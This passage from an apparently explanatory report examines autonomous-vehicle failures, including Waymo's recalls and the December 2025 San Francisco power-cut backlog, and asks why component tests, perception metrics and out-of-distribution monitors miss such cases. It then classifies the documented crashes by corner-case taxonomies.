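Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covers the same 4,488 vehicles as the freeway recall. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Waymo has linked no other crash to the defect, but a count of crashes would not include any cars that moved off against an officer's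 instruction without hitting anything.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that some blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening.

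The software did have a category for a dark signal. According to Waymo's account of the outage, its cars treat one as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they then take turns, but a car may "occasionally request a confirmation check" from staff before it proceeds. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

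The figure of 7,000 shows that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but not how often they failed, because Waymo does not say how many requests there were or how many cars stood waiting. If one attempt in a hundred had ended in a long wait, about 70 cars would have been stranded, enough to block many junctions.

#### When many cars request help at once

A dark traffic light that a car was unsure about was a known unknown, and the problem was that so many cars requested help at once. To see how delays build up, suppose a company has 800 cars in a city and 40 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, or about 13 a minute across all the cars, so the assistants are mostly idle.

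Then the power fails, and each car meets a dark traffic light every three minutes of driving. The table shows what happens as the share of those lights at which the cars request confirmation varies.

| Share of dark signals with a request | Time from request to answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 seconds | About 13 |
| 40% | 2.5 minutes | 200 |
| 100% | 7 minutes | 560 |

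At 40%, a car drives an average of 7.5 minutes between requests. The assistants release 80 cars a minute, so at most 80 × 7.5 = 600 cars can be moving at any time, and the other 200 have to wait. At 10%, the assistants keep up easily. The backlog appears only when the share exceeds about a third, so a company could use the same procedure through several small outages without noticing a problem. Waymo writes that its strategy had been effective during smaller outages. It had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was refining them to match its current scale.

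The example is too optimistic in assuming that waiting cars do not block each other. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment by a legal scholar of automated driving, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while it is still stuck behind another car waiting for an answer. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make the delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

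He also considers explanations unrelated to the number of staff. The power cut may have disabled the mobile network, preventing the cars from receiving answers, or the assistants may have recommended moves that the cars' software rejected as unsafe. Waymo's later account supports the backlog as a cause of some delays but does not rule out either of the other explanations. A rider told The Drive that people were crossing the street because the lights were out, and he believed that his car didn't know what to do. After waiting several minutes and calling customer support, he got out and walked. His car may have been waiting for a gap between pedestrians, in which case a quick confirmation that the signal was dark would not have got it moving.

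#### What a car does while it waits

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the scale of the disruption was concerning. The cars' positions made it worse, because a car in the middle of a junction blocks far more traffic than one at the kerb.

Smith argues that where a car waits should affect how people classify its automation. On the industry's scale, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system may rely on a human to take over. Smith considers a car level 4 if it continues safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better description. He has been pressing for a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions, because without one, a car stopped in the middle of a junction can qualify.

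Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts in the area. This can help the cars judge whether a signal is really out, as well as make them bolder. When a camera finds no lit lamp on a traffic light, either the signal is out or the software has missed the lamp, perhaps because of glare. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is out on an ordinary day, and the software misses a lit lamp one time in 1,000. An apparently dark signal then has only about a 9% chance of being out, so a request for confirmation is well worth the delay. If the car knows that 90% of the signals in the district are out, the probability rises above 99.9%, and a request adds almost nothing.

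Cars could also benefit from sharing confirmations with one another. Once an assistant has confirmed that a signal is dark, the next hundred cars at that junction do not need to ask again, at least until the power returns. Smith suspects that treating each vehicle as independent makes this sort of coordination difficult. Waymo does not say whether its cars share confirmations.

Information about the outage would not be enough for a car to get through a crowd of pedestrians or follow an officer's gestures. According to Waymo, police had to direct traffic by hand at San Francisco's junctions during the power cut. A car that proceeded more decisively there would also have needed to retain an officer's instruction while passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. Waymo's software failed to do this in May 2026, and the company did not finish correcting the fault until that November.

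## Why tests of the learned components miss these situations

In the May 2026 crash, passing traffic hid a police officer from a Waymo car. A test of the component that detects officers would probably have found nothing wrong. Similarly, Cruise's software labelled the articulated bus correctly before the Cruise car ran into the back of it.

A detector can also be wrong without affecting the drive. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) ranked recorded driving scenes by how much a leading object detector's errors would change a car's path. In the scene where the errors mattered least, the detector reported several pedestrians who did not exist, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and would have stayed there anyway.

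An error rate measured on one component can therefore overstate the danger or understate it, depending on the rest of the vehicle.

### The same two detectors in three vehicles

The difference can be large. In an invented example, three vehicles carry the same camera model, which misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and the same lidar model, which misses 2 in 100.

| How the vehicle uses the models | Pedestrians the vehicle misses |
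|---|---|
| Either detection is enough, and the misses are independent | 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000 |
| Either detection is enough, but half of the camera's misses share a cause with the lidar's | At least 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 200 |
| The camera has priority, as in Madala and Do's example | 1 in 100 |

The third vehicle misses fifty times as many pedestrians as the first, although testing the two models separately would give the same results for all three vehicles. Both models might miss the same pedestrian because of heavy rain, or because a parked van leaves only the person's head and shoulders visible to either sensor.

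Improving a model can also have no effect on the vehicle. Suppose engineers halve the camera's misses to 1 in 200. The first and third vehicles then miss half as many pedestrians. But if the improvement removes only misses that the lidar already covered, the second vehicle still misses at least 1 in 200.

Engineers can measure the overlap by running both models on the same recordings. Among 10,000 pedestrians, they would expect about 2 joint misses if the errors were independent and at least 50 if half of the camera model's misses had a cause that also made the lidar model miss. This test takes little work, but a team that tests its camera model on one set of data and its lidar model on another cannot run it. The test reveals only the shared causes that occur in the recordings.

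### Scoring a detector by its effect on the drive

The usual scores for object detectors count missed and false objects largely regardless of where they are. Philion and colleagues wanted a score that reflects how an error affects the car's path. They trained a neural network planner on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. The planner takes a map and the objects from the past two seconds, and outputs probabilities for the car's position over roughly the next four seconds.

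To score a detector, the researchers run the planner twice, once with the true objects, which people have marked by hand, and once with the detector's output. The score adds up the differences between the two forecasts:

PKL = Σ D(*Pₜ* ‖ *Qₜ*), with D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

*Pₜ* is the forecast for time *t* from the true objects, *Qₜ* is the forecast from the detected ones, and *x* runs over the possible positions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best possible score is zero, which occurs when the two forecasts agree.

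In a simple example with invented numbers, the planner can only drive on or stop, and it gives driving on a probability of 90% when it receives the true objects. If the detector misses a distant parked car and the probability falls to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002. If the detector reports a non-existent car directly ahead and the probability falls to 10%, the divergence is about 1.76, nearly 900 times as large, although a simple count would record one error in each case.

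Philion and colleagues tested the score by deleting five vehicles at a time from a scene. The dataset's standard score barely changed with the distance or speed of the deleted vehicles, whereas the new score was worse when they were close or fast. The researchers also showed people two faulty versions of the same scene, chosen so that the two scores differed on which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the respondents were online workers without special training, and some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task. The study also measured opinions about danger, which can't replace evidence about crashes.

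*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that changing the planner can also change the score, even for the same detections, so engineers should compare scores only if they come from the same planner.

A more serious limit for vehicle-level unknowns is that correct detections always get a perfect score of zero. If a planner drove past a stopped school bus that the detector had reported correctly, the score would still be zero, because the planner would do the same if given the true objects. The method discounts harmless detector errors but misses cases where the vehicle acts wrongly on correct detections.

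### When a better detector makes the drive worse

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) examined whether better detection leads to better decisions. They ran the same detector on each camera image at low and high resolution, and passed both results to the same driving software. One version of that software was a simple controller that keeps speed, slows down or brakes hard. Its "loss" penalises braking too little, braking needlessly and changing the command.

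The higher resolution changed the controller's loss in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes images, or about 8%. Across the datasets and driving software tested, 34% to 62% of the upgrades that changed the loss increased it.

In one image, for example, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software, estimating its position from a single camera image, wrongly placed it in the path, and the controller braked hard. The low-resolution detector's miss had hidden this position error. An engineer who compared only the two detectors would have recorded the change as an improvement.

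In a larger test of 850 scenes, using high resolution for every image did not reliably reduce the braking loss. Someone who knew the outcomes in advance could have cut the loss by 31% by using high resolution for at most one image in five.

These percentages probably do not apply to robotaxis. Cong and Luong did not retrain their detectors on driving images, the controller has only three commands, and each test covers a single decision instead of a whole drive. A vehicle with lidar would also locate the bus far more accurately. But the same thing can happen in any vehicle where one component's error compensates for another's.

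### How many misses make a hazard

Tests usually score a detector on each frame separately, but a tracker bridges short gaps, so a hazard generally requires many misses. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculate how many. They use the term "hazardous misperception pattern" for a driving situation combined with a sequence of errors that would make it dangerous.

In their case study, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, using a lidar detector, PointPillars, that processes ten frames a second. Using physics and simulation, the researchers found that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a crash in the worst case. The tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times for such a crash to happen.

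On KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the misses are independent and *p* is the chance of a miss in one frame, the chance of 14 or more is

Σ C(55, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 14 to 55

where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55. To be cautious, the researchers set *p* at 6.7%, the upper end of its margin of error, and got a chance of about 1 in 87,000. A detector that misses one frame in twenty can therefore be fairly safe in this situation.

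For crowded scenes, the calculation gave a risk of about 1 in 500 approaches. These scenes made up about 4% of the data but contributed nearly 90% of the total risk, which was 1 in 10,000 approaches. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes than elsewhere, at 4.5%, but the researchers had only 67 such frames to test, so the upper end of the margin of error was 11%. The calculation used that upper end. With the measured rate, the same formula gives about 1 in 10 million. The engineers therefore most need more test data from crowded scenes.

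Calculating risk from the miss rate per frame works less well for unusual vehicles. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses a strange-looking car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame, so the misses are not independent. Suppose that one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never finds. The miss rate per frame would rise only from 5.2% to 5.3%, well within the margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, so a good test result could hide the problem. Yet unless another sensor finds these cars, the autonomous vehicle would fail to detect 1 stopped car in 1,000 throughout its approach, which is ten times the total risk that the researchers calculated.

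### Alarms on a single model

If tests cannot include every strange car, a monitor could at least raise an alarm when a model receives "out-of-distribution" data, meaning data that differ from its training data. Some monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data, while others rely on the model's uncertainty.

A model's uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are accurate. Engineers can calibrate a model so that about 90 of every 100 predictions given a probability of 0.9 are correct. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* that calibration relies on data similar to the training data. On unfamiliar data the model is no longer calibrated, so it can give a wrong prediction a high probability when a warning would be most useful.

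Even a perfect alarm for unfamiliar data would not show whether the vehicle was in danger. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should judge such data by their effect on the whole robot's decisions. In one of their examples, a delivery drone with a bird detector trained only on pictures of land birds encounters waterbirds. An alarm would correctly flag the waterbirds as unfamiliar, but the drone may avoid them just as well as it avoids land birds.

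Familiar data can also be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can fail on rare inputs even when the world has not changed since its training. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the buses, their lights and their stop arms were all ordinary. A monitor on the detector would have had nothing unusual to flag, because the problem was in what the software inferred about the bus's delay. The language-model monitors that check for odd combinations of familiar objects might not have helped either, since a school bus picking up children is a normal scene.

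False alarms are another difficulty. If a vehicle has 20 models that each process ten frames a second, and each model's monitor raises a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000, the vehicle gets a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. It cannot slow down for every alarm, so it needs a way to determine which ones matter.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a way to do this. Their system starts when a fault detector reports that perception has probably failed. In one of their examples, the radar detects an obstacle, the camera does not, and the vehicle gives the camera priority. The system then builds an alternative scene that contains the radar's obstacle, forecasts how both scenes will develop, and calculates

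*R* = P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

*A* is how dangerous the vehicle's planned path is in the scene as perceived, and *B* is how dangerous it is in the alternative scene. In the best-performing version, *θ* is the level that *A* stays below in 99% of the forecasts. A high *R* means the plan appears safe but would be dangerous if the alternative scene were correct. The system raises an alarm if it can establish with 90% confidence that *R* is above 0.9.

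Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated drives with deliberate faults, such as missing vehicles, non-existent obstacles and wrong speeds. The fault caused no collision in 76 of the drives. This share can't be applied to real traffic, because the researchers designed the drives and placed 40 of the missing or non-existent objects outside the car's path. The system warned of 22 of the 24 collisions, on average 4.7 seconds ahead, and raised false alarms in 5 of the 76 harmless drives. A more cautious method, which assumes that other road users may steer towards a collision, caught 23 collisions but raised false alarms in about 71 of the harmless drives.

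The system achieved this impressive result after the researchers told it which fault had occurred and made the alternative scene by adding small errors to the true one. On a real road, the vehicle would have to build that scene itself. The method also assumes that at least one module has the right answer, so it suits unknown knowns but not unknown unknowns, where no part of the vehicle has the information needed to build the alternative scene.

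### How little a clean record proves

Driving the whole vehicle on real roads would expose errors in any part of it, including the rules that connect the components. But the situations are rare, and a test fleet may never meet them. Suppose that a certain kind of event occurs at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

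e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

If a hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars drives 1.5 million miles in a year without the event, the event could still occur as often as once every 500,000 miles. At that rate, a hypothetical commercial fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 400,000 miles a day and have one event about every 30 hours.

Deaths are much rarer. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares the odds of dying in a car crash during each mile driven with the odds of winning the Powerball top prize with three tickets. That is about one death per 97 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 290 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. The commercial fleet would take two years to drive that far, and the test fleet would take almost 200.

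Software updates make the task harder because a new release can introduce a defect, as happened with the articulated bus and the school buses. If the commercial fleet received new software every six weeks, it would drive about 17 million miles on each version. Driving that far without an event would show that the rate is below about one in 5.6 million miles. The formula also assumes that events are independent, but one badly towed pickup or closed freeway lane can mislead several cars in a row.

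#### The long tail

The bound applies to one kind of event at a time, and there may be very many kinds. Koopman argues that driving has a "long tail", a huge number of situations that are each very unlikely but together cause too much risk to ignore. Even a large set of driving data will lack most of these situations, just as a million lottery tickets will probably not include a top prize.

The table is a made-up example of why the number of kinds of rare situation matters. In every row, a car meets a rare situation of some kind once every 10,000 miles on average, and all the kinds in a row are equally common.

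| Kinds of rare situation | Each occurs once every | Share of kinds the test fleet meets in a year | Share the commercial fleet meets in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million miles | 78% | Practically all |
| 10,000 | 100 million miles | 1.5% | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion miles | 0.015% | 1.4% |

If engineers could fix each kind of situation after meeting it once, a year of fixes would eliminate nearly all of the commercial fleet's risk in the first row but leave almost 99% of it in the last. The rate of trouble would start out the same in both rows, so engineers could not tell from an early safety record which row describes the real world.

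Koopman adds that a situation can be new even when everything in it is familiar. If a person is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go once the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a movable pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but just 200 familiar things can form more than 1.3 million groups of three.

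Most of those groups have no special meaning for a driver, so the count overstates the problem. A general rule can also cover many situations at once, as with traffic breaks. Koopman accepts that a vehicle needs to have met only enough rare situations to make the remaining risk tolerable, not all of them. He thinks that point is at least a decade away, if companies can reach it at all. Until then, he expects them to depend on remote assistance, which requires the vehicle to recognise when it needs help.

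His definition of an edge case is less convincing. He says that whenever a vehicle makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition met something it was "under-trained on". This fits a detector that has seen too few people in yellow raincoats, but it doesn't fit the Tempe crash well. More training might have made the labels more stable, but it would not have changed Uber's rule about tracking history.

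### What component tests do well

Philion and colleagues noted in 2020 that road tests are also slow, because they require many miles of driving, and hard to repeat, because the situations differ each time. They added that simulators at the time could give only biased estimates of real performance.

Testing a component is far quicker. Engineers need about 9,500 pictures of pedestrians to measure a camera model's miss rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points. At 30 pictures a second, a computer can process them in a little over five minutes. The engineers can then change the model and run the same pictures again, so any difference in the result comes from the change and not from the weather or the traffic.

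Component tests also locate faults. When a car hits a pole, the cause could be the detector, the map, the damage score or the planner. Testing the damage scores directly would show whether they need repair before any car crashes.

Neural networks have few good alternatives to testing. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the methods that ISO 26262 recommends for checking software, giving more weight to those it recommends most strongly. About 97% of the testing methods still work on a component that people can't interpret, if it has a specification. Only 26% of the verification methods do, since many require an engineer to read and understand the code. Without a specification, about half of the testing methods no longer work, even if people can interpret the component.

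A full specification for perception is hard to write because nobody can state exactly what makes something look like a pedestrian. Engineers can more easily specify how well a detector must perform for the vehicle to drive safely. Salay and colleagues do this by deriving a limit on missed frames from the distance a car needs to stop. Their method still uses an ordinary component test, but it counts only errors that could contribute to a crash. This makes component tests much more informative about situations that engineers have thought of.

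Engineers may also misjudge which components to test most thoroughly. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that a perception component judges suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, this component receives the lowest rating under ISO 26262, which carries no special safety requirements. But if it wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs steering. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a team that follows the ratings could give the least scrutiny to the component that determines whether the car is within its operational design domain.

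## What the cases share, where they differ and how to classify them

Classifying cases by what the car did would group together errors with different causes. Some of Waymo's cars passed school buses because they wrongly made way for other road users, while another passed one on East Oltorf Street because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Both cases would be listed under "passed a school bus", although fixing one cause would not fix the other.

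It is more useful to classify the cases by the wrong conclusion on which the vehicle acted. There are six kinds:

- what an object is or means (the moon, the traffic lights on a truck, the BMW's roadside number, the bus on East Oltorf Street)
- where an object will go (the woman with a bicycle, the towed pickup, the articulated bus)
- whether the vehicle can drive over, into or past something (flood water, the utility pole, chains and gates)
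- the vehicle's own state, including who is under it or touching it (the Cruise crash of October 2023, the Zoox scooter crash)
- what another road user intends (the school buses of 2025)
- who controls the road (closed lanes, the traffic break, the hidden police officer, dark traffic lights)

The table lists the origin of each error separately because the kind of conclusion the car reached does not show where the error began. In Tempe, the car acted on a wrong forecast of motion, but the forecast was wrong partly because the labels were wrong. The table's rows follow the order of the list, and "not stated" means that the information is not in the public record.

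| True situation | Vehicle's reading | Correctly detected | Where the error arose | Asked for help | Recurred after a fix | Would correct component outputs have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021: low, yellow moon | Yellow traffic light | A yellow light source | Detector | No; a driver supervised | Not stated | Yes |
| Tesla, 2021: truck carrying unlit traffic lights | Traffic lights fixed to the road | Traffic lights | No check on whether the lights controlled anything | No; a driver supervised | Not stated | No |
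| BMW: writing or numbers beside a 30 mph road | Much higher speed limit | Some writing or a number | Camera reading, used without a cross-check | No; a driver supervised | No fix; BMW found no fault | Depends on what the camera read |
| Waymo, January 2026: school bus loading children | No school bus with active signals | A possible school bus | Remote assistant's answer and the weight the car gave it | Yes; the answer was wrong | Not stated | Not stated |
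| Uber, 2018: woman pushing a bicycle across the road | Stationary object, or traffic in the left lane | Her position, for over four seconds | Changing labels and the rule that discarded her earlier positions | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact | None known | Probably |
| Waymo, 2023: pickup towed backwards at an angle | Probably a vehicle about to clear the lane | Probably the pickup's position | Prediction | Not stated | None known | Not stated |
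| Cruise, March 2023: articulated bus slowing down | Bus still moving ahead | The type of bus and its rear section | Prediction based on the hidden front section | Not stated | Not in Cruise's tests | Not stated |
| Waymo, April 2026: deep flood water | Water the car could enter slowly | Water that might be impassable | Not stated; probably planning | None mentioned | Cars got stuck again under interim limits | Not stated |
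| Waymo, 2024: utility pole in an alley | Object that would do little damage | The pole | Damage score and map | Not stated | None known | Yes, if a learned component set the score |
| Waymo, 2022 to 2024: chains and gates | Probably an open way | Not stated | Detection or response | Not stated | None listed after the rollout | Depends on the collision |
| Cruise, October 2023: pedestrian under the car | Side impact, safe to pull over | A collision with a probable pedestrian | Estimated position, pullover rule and map | Yes; the car moved before anyone answered | No later driverless service to judge by | Unclear |
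| Zoox, 2025: scooter rider lying beside the car | Clear to move off | Not stated | Detection close to the car | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Waymo, 2025: school bus stopped for children | Bus held up by the car | The bus and, if the car stopped for them, its signals | Forecast of intention and order of priority | None mentioned | Cars kept passing buses; causes unclear | In some cases |
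| Waymo, 2026: freeway lanes closed for work | Open lanes, or a lesser danger than other hazards | Not stated | Recognition, priority or both | Not stated | Yes; eleven more entries | In some cases |
| Waymo, November 2026: police traffic break | Probably a slow car to overtake | Probably the patrol car | Not stated | Not stated | No software fix yet | Probably not |
| Waymo, May 2026: officer's order to stop, still in force | Clear junction | The officer and the order | Memory of the order | Not stated | Too early to tell | Probably not |
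| Waymo, December 2025: traffic lights without power | Signals that might be out | The dark signals, in most cases | Confirmation requests and a shortage of answers | Yes; many answers came late | Not stated | Probably not |

### What the misreadings have in common

In most rows, the vehicle mistook a rare situation for a more common one that resembled it. A trailer at an angle usually straightens out, a minor side impact usually leaves nobody under the car, and a junction with no officer in view is usually an ordinary junction. Rules and models suited to the common situation are right nearly every time, so developers can't simply remove them.

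Four cases share a problem with memory. The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, lost track of the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car and dropped the officer's order. Zoox's vehicles could start moving without continuing to detect a person beside them. But longer memory would not fix every case. The Cruise car that hit the articulated bus kept relying on a forecast for the hidden front section even after the visible rear section had slowed.

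The vehicles are known to have asked staff for help in only three of the cases. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) write in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* that companies often activate remote assistance as soon as the software detects an unusual situation or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. This does not help when the software misreads a situation as an ordinary one. The three requests each failed in a different way, but they are poor evidence about remote assistance as a whole, because a request that prevents an accident does not lead to a recall report.

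Floods, school buses and freeway closures all caused further trouble after Waymo had taken corrective action. These are broad categories that come in many forms, whereas the fixes for the towed pickup, the articulated bus and the utility pole addressed narrow combinations of conditions. Such rare situations might not have come up again even without a fix, so this contrast doesn't show that narrow defects are easier to repair. If a badly towed pickup misled the fleet once every two years on average, a useless fix would still be followed by a year without a repeat about 61% of the time.

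### How much better components would have helped

Correct outputs from the learned components would have prevented the misreading of the moon and probably the Tempe crash. They would also have prevented the collision with the pole if a learned component set the pole's damage score. They would probably have made no difference in the cases of the truck carrying traffic lights, the traffic break, the hidden officer or the queues at dark traffic lights.

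In four more cases, including the freeway closures, the answer varies or depends on a missing detail. The public record is inconclusive on the other six.

Seven fairly clear answers are too few to support a percentage, and the cases they come from were not randomly sampled. But the answers do show that both kinds of failure occur on real roads.

The answers also depend on how a company builds its software. If a single network turns sensor data directly into a path, the path is the only output, and a "correct" output would by definition have prevented every accident. Asking whether a correct output would have prevented an accident is useful only when the software has separate components with their own tasks.

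### Few confirmed unknown unknowns

A strict test for an unknown known follows from Madala and Do's example of the ignored lidar. One part of the vehicle must have produced the right information, and another must have overridden or discarded it. The four cases that pass are Tempe, the articulated bus, the school buses that cars had already stopped for, and the hidden officer.

The flood in San Antonio, the dark traffic lights and the bus on East Oltorf Street were known unknowns, at least at first, because the cars registered some uncertainty. The failure was in the response to that uncertainty.

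None of the seventeen cases is a confirmed unknown unknown. The best candidates are the traffic break, which the software may have had no way to represent as an order, and the legs sticking out from under the Cruise car.

The moon case is harder to classify. The detector probably had no category for the moon, which suggests an unknown unknown. But the car's cameras had recorded evidence that the object was not a traffic light. A car at 50 km/h passes a traffic light 50 metres ahead in less than four seconds, whereas the moon stays ahead until the road turns.

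Whether such evidence counts as knowledge depends on the function *f* in Madala and Do's definition, which turns direct knowledge into inferences. If *f* covers only the inferences the software can make, the moon was outside the car's knowledge. If it covers any inference a person could draw from the recordings, the moon was an unknown known, and so is almost anything a sensor has picked up. The narrow reading is more useful because it describes what the vehicle could have done. The pedestrian under the Cruise car was mostly an unknown known on the wide reading, but closer to an unknown unknown on the narrow one, because no component could combine the signs of where she was.

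Good documentation favours the wide reading. The timelines investigators published for Tempe and the October 2023 crash show which clues the software ignored. If Uber had filed only a short notice that its software could mispredict people crossing away from crosswalks, the Tempe crash would look much more like an unknown unknown. Because Waymo's filing is short, the towed pickup may look less like an unknown known than it was.

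The utility pole fits neither class. The car detected the pole but gave it the wrong score. Madala and Do count wrong inferences as part of an agent's knowledge, so the pole was not an unknown unknown. No other part of the car is known to have had the right score, so the car was not ignoring correct information either.

### Corner cases by level

Researchers who work on perception usually speak of "corner cases", meaning unexpected or unusual situations that a vehicle meets while driving. In 2020, Breitenstein and colleagues sorted them into five levels, in order of how hard they should be to detect. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, give examples of each:

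- pixel level: glare or a dead pixel
- domain level: a change of place or weather, such as heavy snow
- object level: an unfamiliar object, such as a bear in a residential street
- scene level: familiar objects in an unusual place or number
- scenario level: a pattern that appears only over several images, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer

Several of the documented cases are easy to classify. The moon belongs at the object level if it was missing from the training data. The lights on the truck belong at the scene level. So do the freeway closures, because the examples given for that level include extra signs around a construction site and cones marking an oil spill that is no longer visible. Herzberg's crossing belongs at the scenario level.

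One of their harmless examples, a small car parked at right angles to the kerb, resembles the towed pickup. The car at first looks as if it is pulling out because of the direction it faces. If Waymo's software inferred the pickup's motion from the direction of its body, the same confusion led to two collisions.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme from cameras to lidar and radar. It grouped the levels into a sensor layer, a content layer for single images or scans, and a temporal layer for sequences. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces the first paper's chart, which lists people on a billboard as a scene-level case. Stop signs pictured on billboards would also be scene-level cases.

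Heidecker and colleagues also added a method layer for problems caused by the machine-learning method or its data rather than the street. *What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, 2023) describes these as internal corner cases, such as an object that the software fails to detect. The pole's damage score could belong in this layer if a learned component produced it.

Neither scheme clearly covers rules that connect working components, such as Uber's rule about tracking history, Cruise's decision to pull over and Waymo's courtesy towards buses. In the school-bus cases, the bus, its signals and its position were all ordinary, so a team using the levels as a checklist of causes would have had no reason to examine them.

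The researchers designed the levels to help engineers collect data and choose detection methods, so this is not really a fault. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, for instance, turned the levels into a machine-readable vocabulary of 100 classes from which software can generate simulated scenarios.

An idea in the earlier work by Bogdoll and colleagues (2021) is relevant to the hidden officer. In a series of three images, a turning vehicle briefly hides a pedestrian. A description of the middle image alone would omit her, so they propose keeping her in the description and marking her as not visible. Waymo's software needed to keep a similar record of the officer and his order.

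### Corner cases by training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists reflect what people find unusual. They point out that earlier work treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some systems from BMW and Daimler drive themselves only in traffic jams. They define a corner case by its probability under the model's training data instead:

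P(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0

Here *x* is the sensor data and *y* is the correct label. In a "semantic" corner case, something unfamiliar appears in part of an otherwise familiar image. In a "co-variate" corner case, the whole image changes, as in fog, but the objects in it remain familiar.

A distribution made up only of the recorded images gives every new image a probability of zero, even one of ordinary traffic. The definition therefore needs some measure of closeness, which the proposed detection methods provide, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest training examples.

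This approach is useful because it defines corner cases relative to a particular model. The moon can be a corner case for one company's detector but not another's, much as Madala and Do's unknowns depend on the agent. The legs under the Cruise car would be a semantic corner case if the training data lacked such images, and the unexpected snowfall would be a covariate one.

The approach works less well for familiar objects. According to Schmidt and colleagues, a known object in an unusual place is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. The truck would therefore be an ordinary input for a detector that finds traffic lights anywhere, even though the car misread it. The articulated bus, which Cruise's cars encountered every day, would not be a corner case either.

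Their definition also implies that a situation stops being a corner case once the training data include it. If Waymo's engineers had added the closures of April and May 2026 to the training data, a similar closure in November would no longer have counted as a corner case, even if the car drove into it.

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios, such as the hidden officer, are hard because the current image lacks necessary information or because the vehicle has to adapt its behaviour. They leave the use of information over time to future work.

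### Elements that contribute to crashes

In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) started from accidents instead of training data. They used 588 collision records, news stories and personal experience to define fifteen classes of things that can contribute to a crash. Four classes cover the vehicle and its driver, including software and maintenance. The others cover the vehicle's surroundings, including weather, animals, road users, and objects on or above the road.

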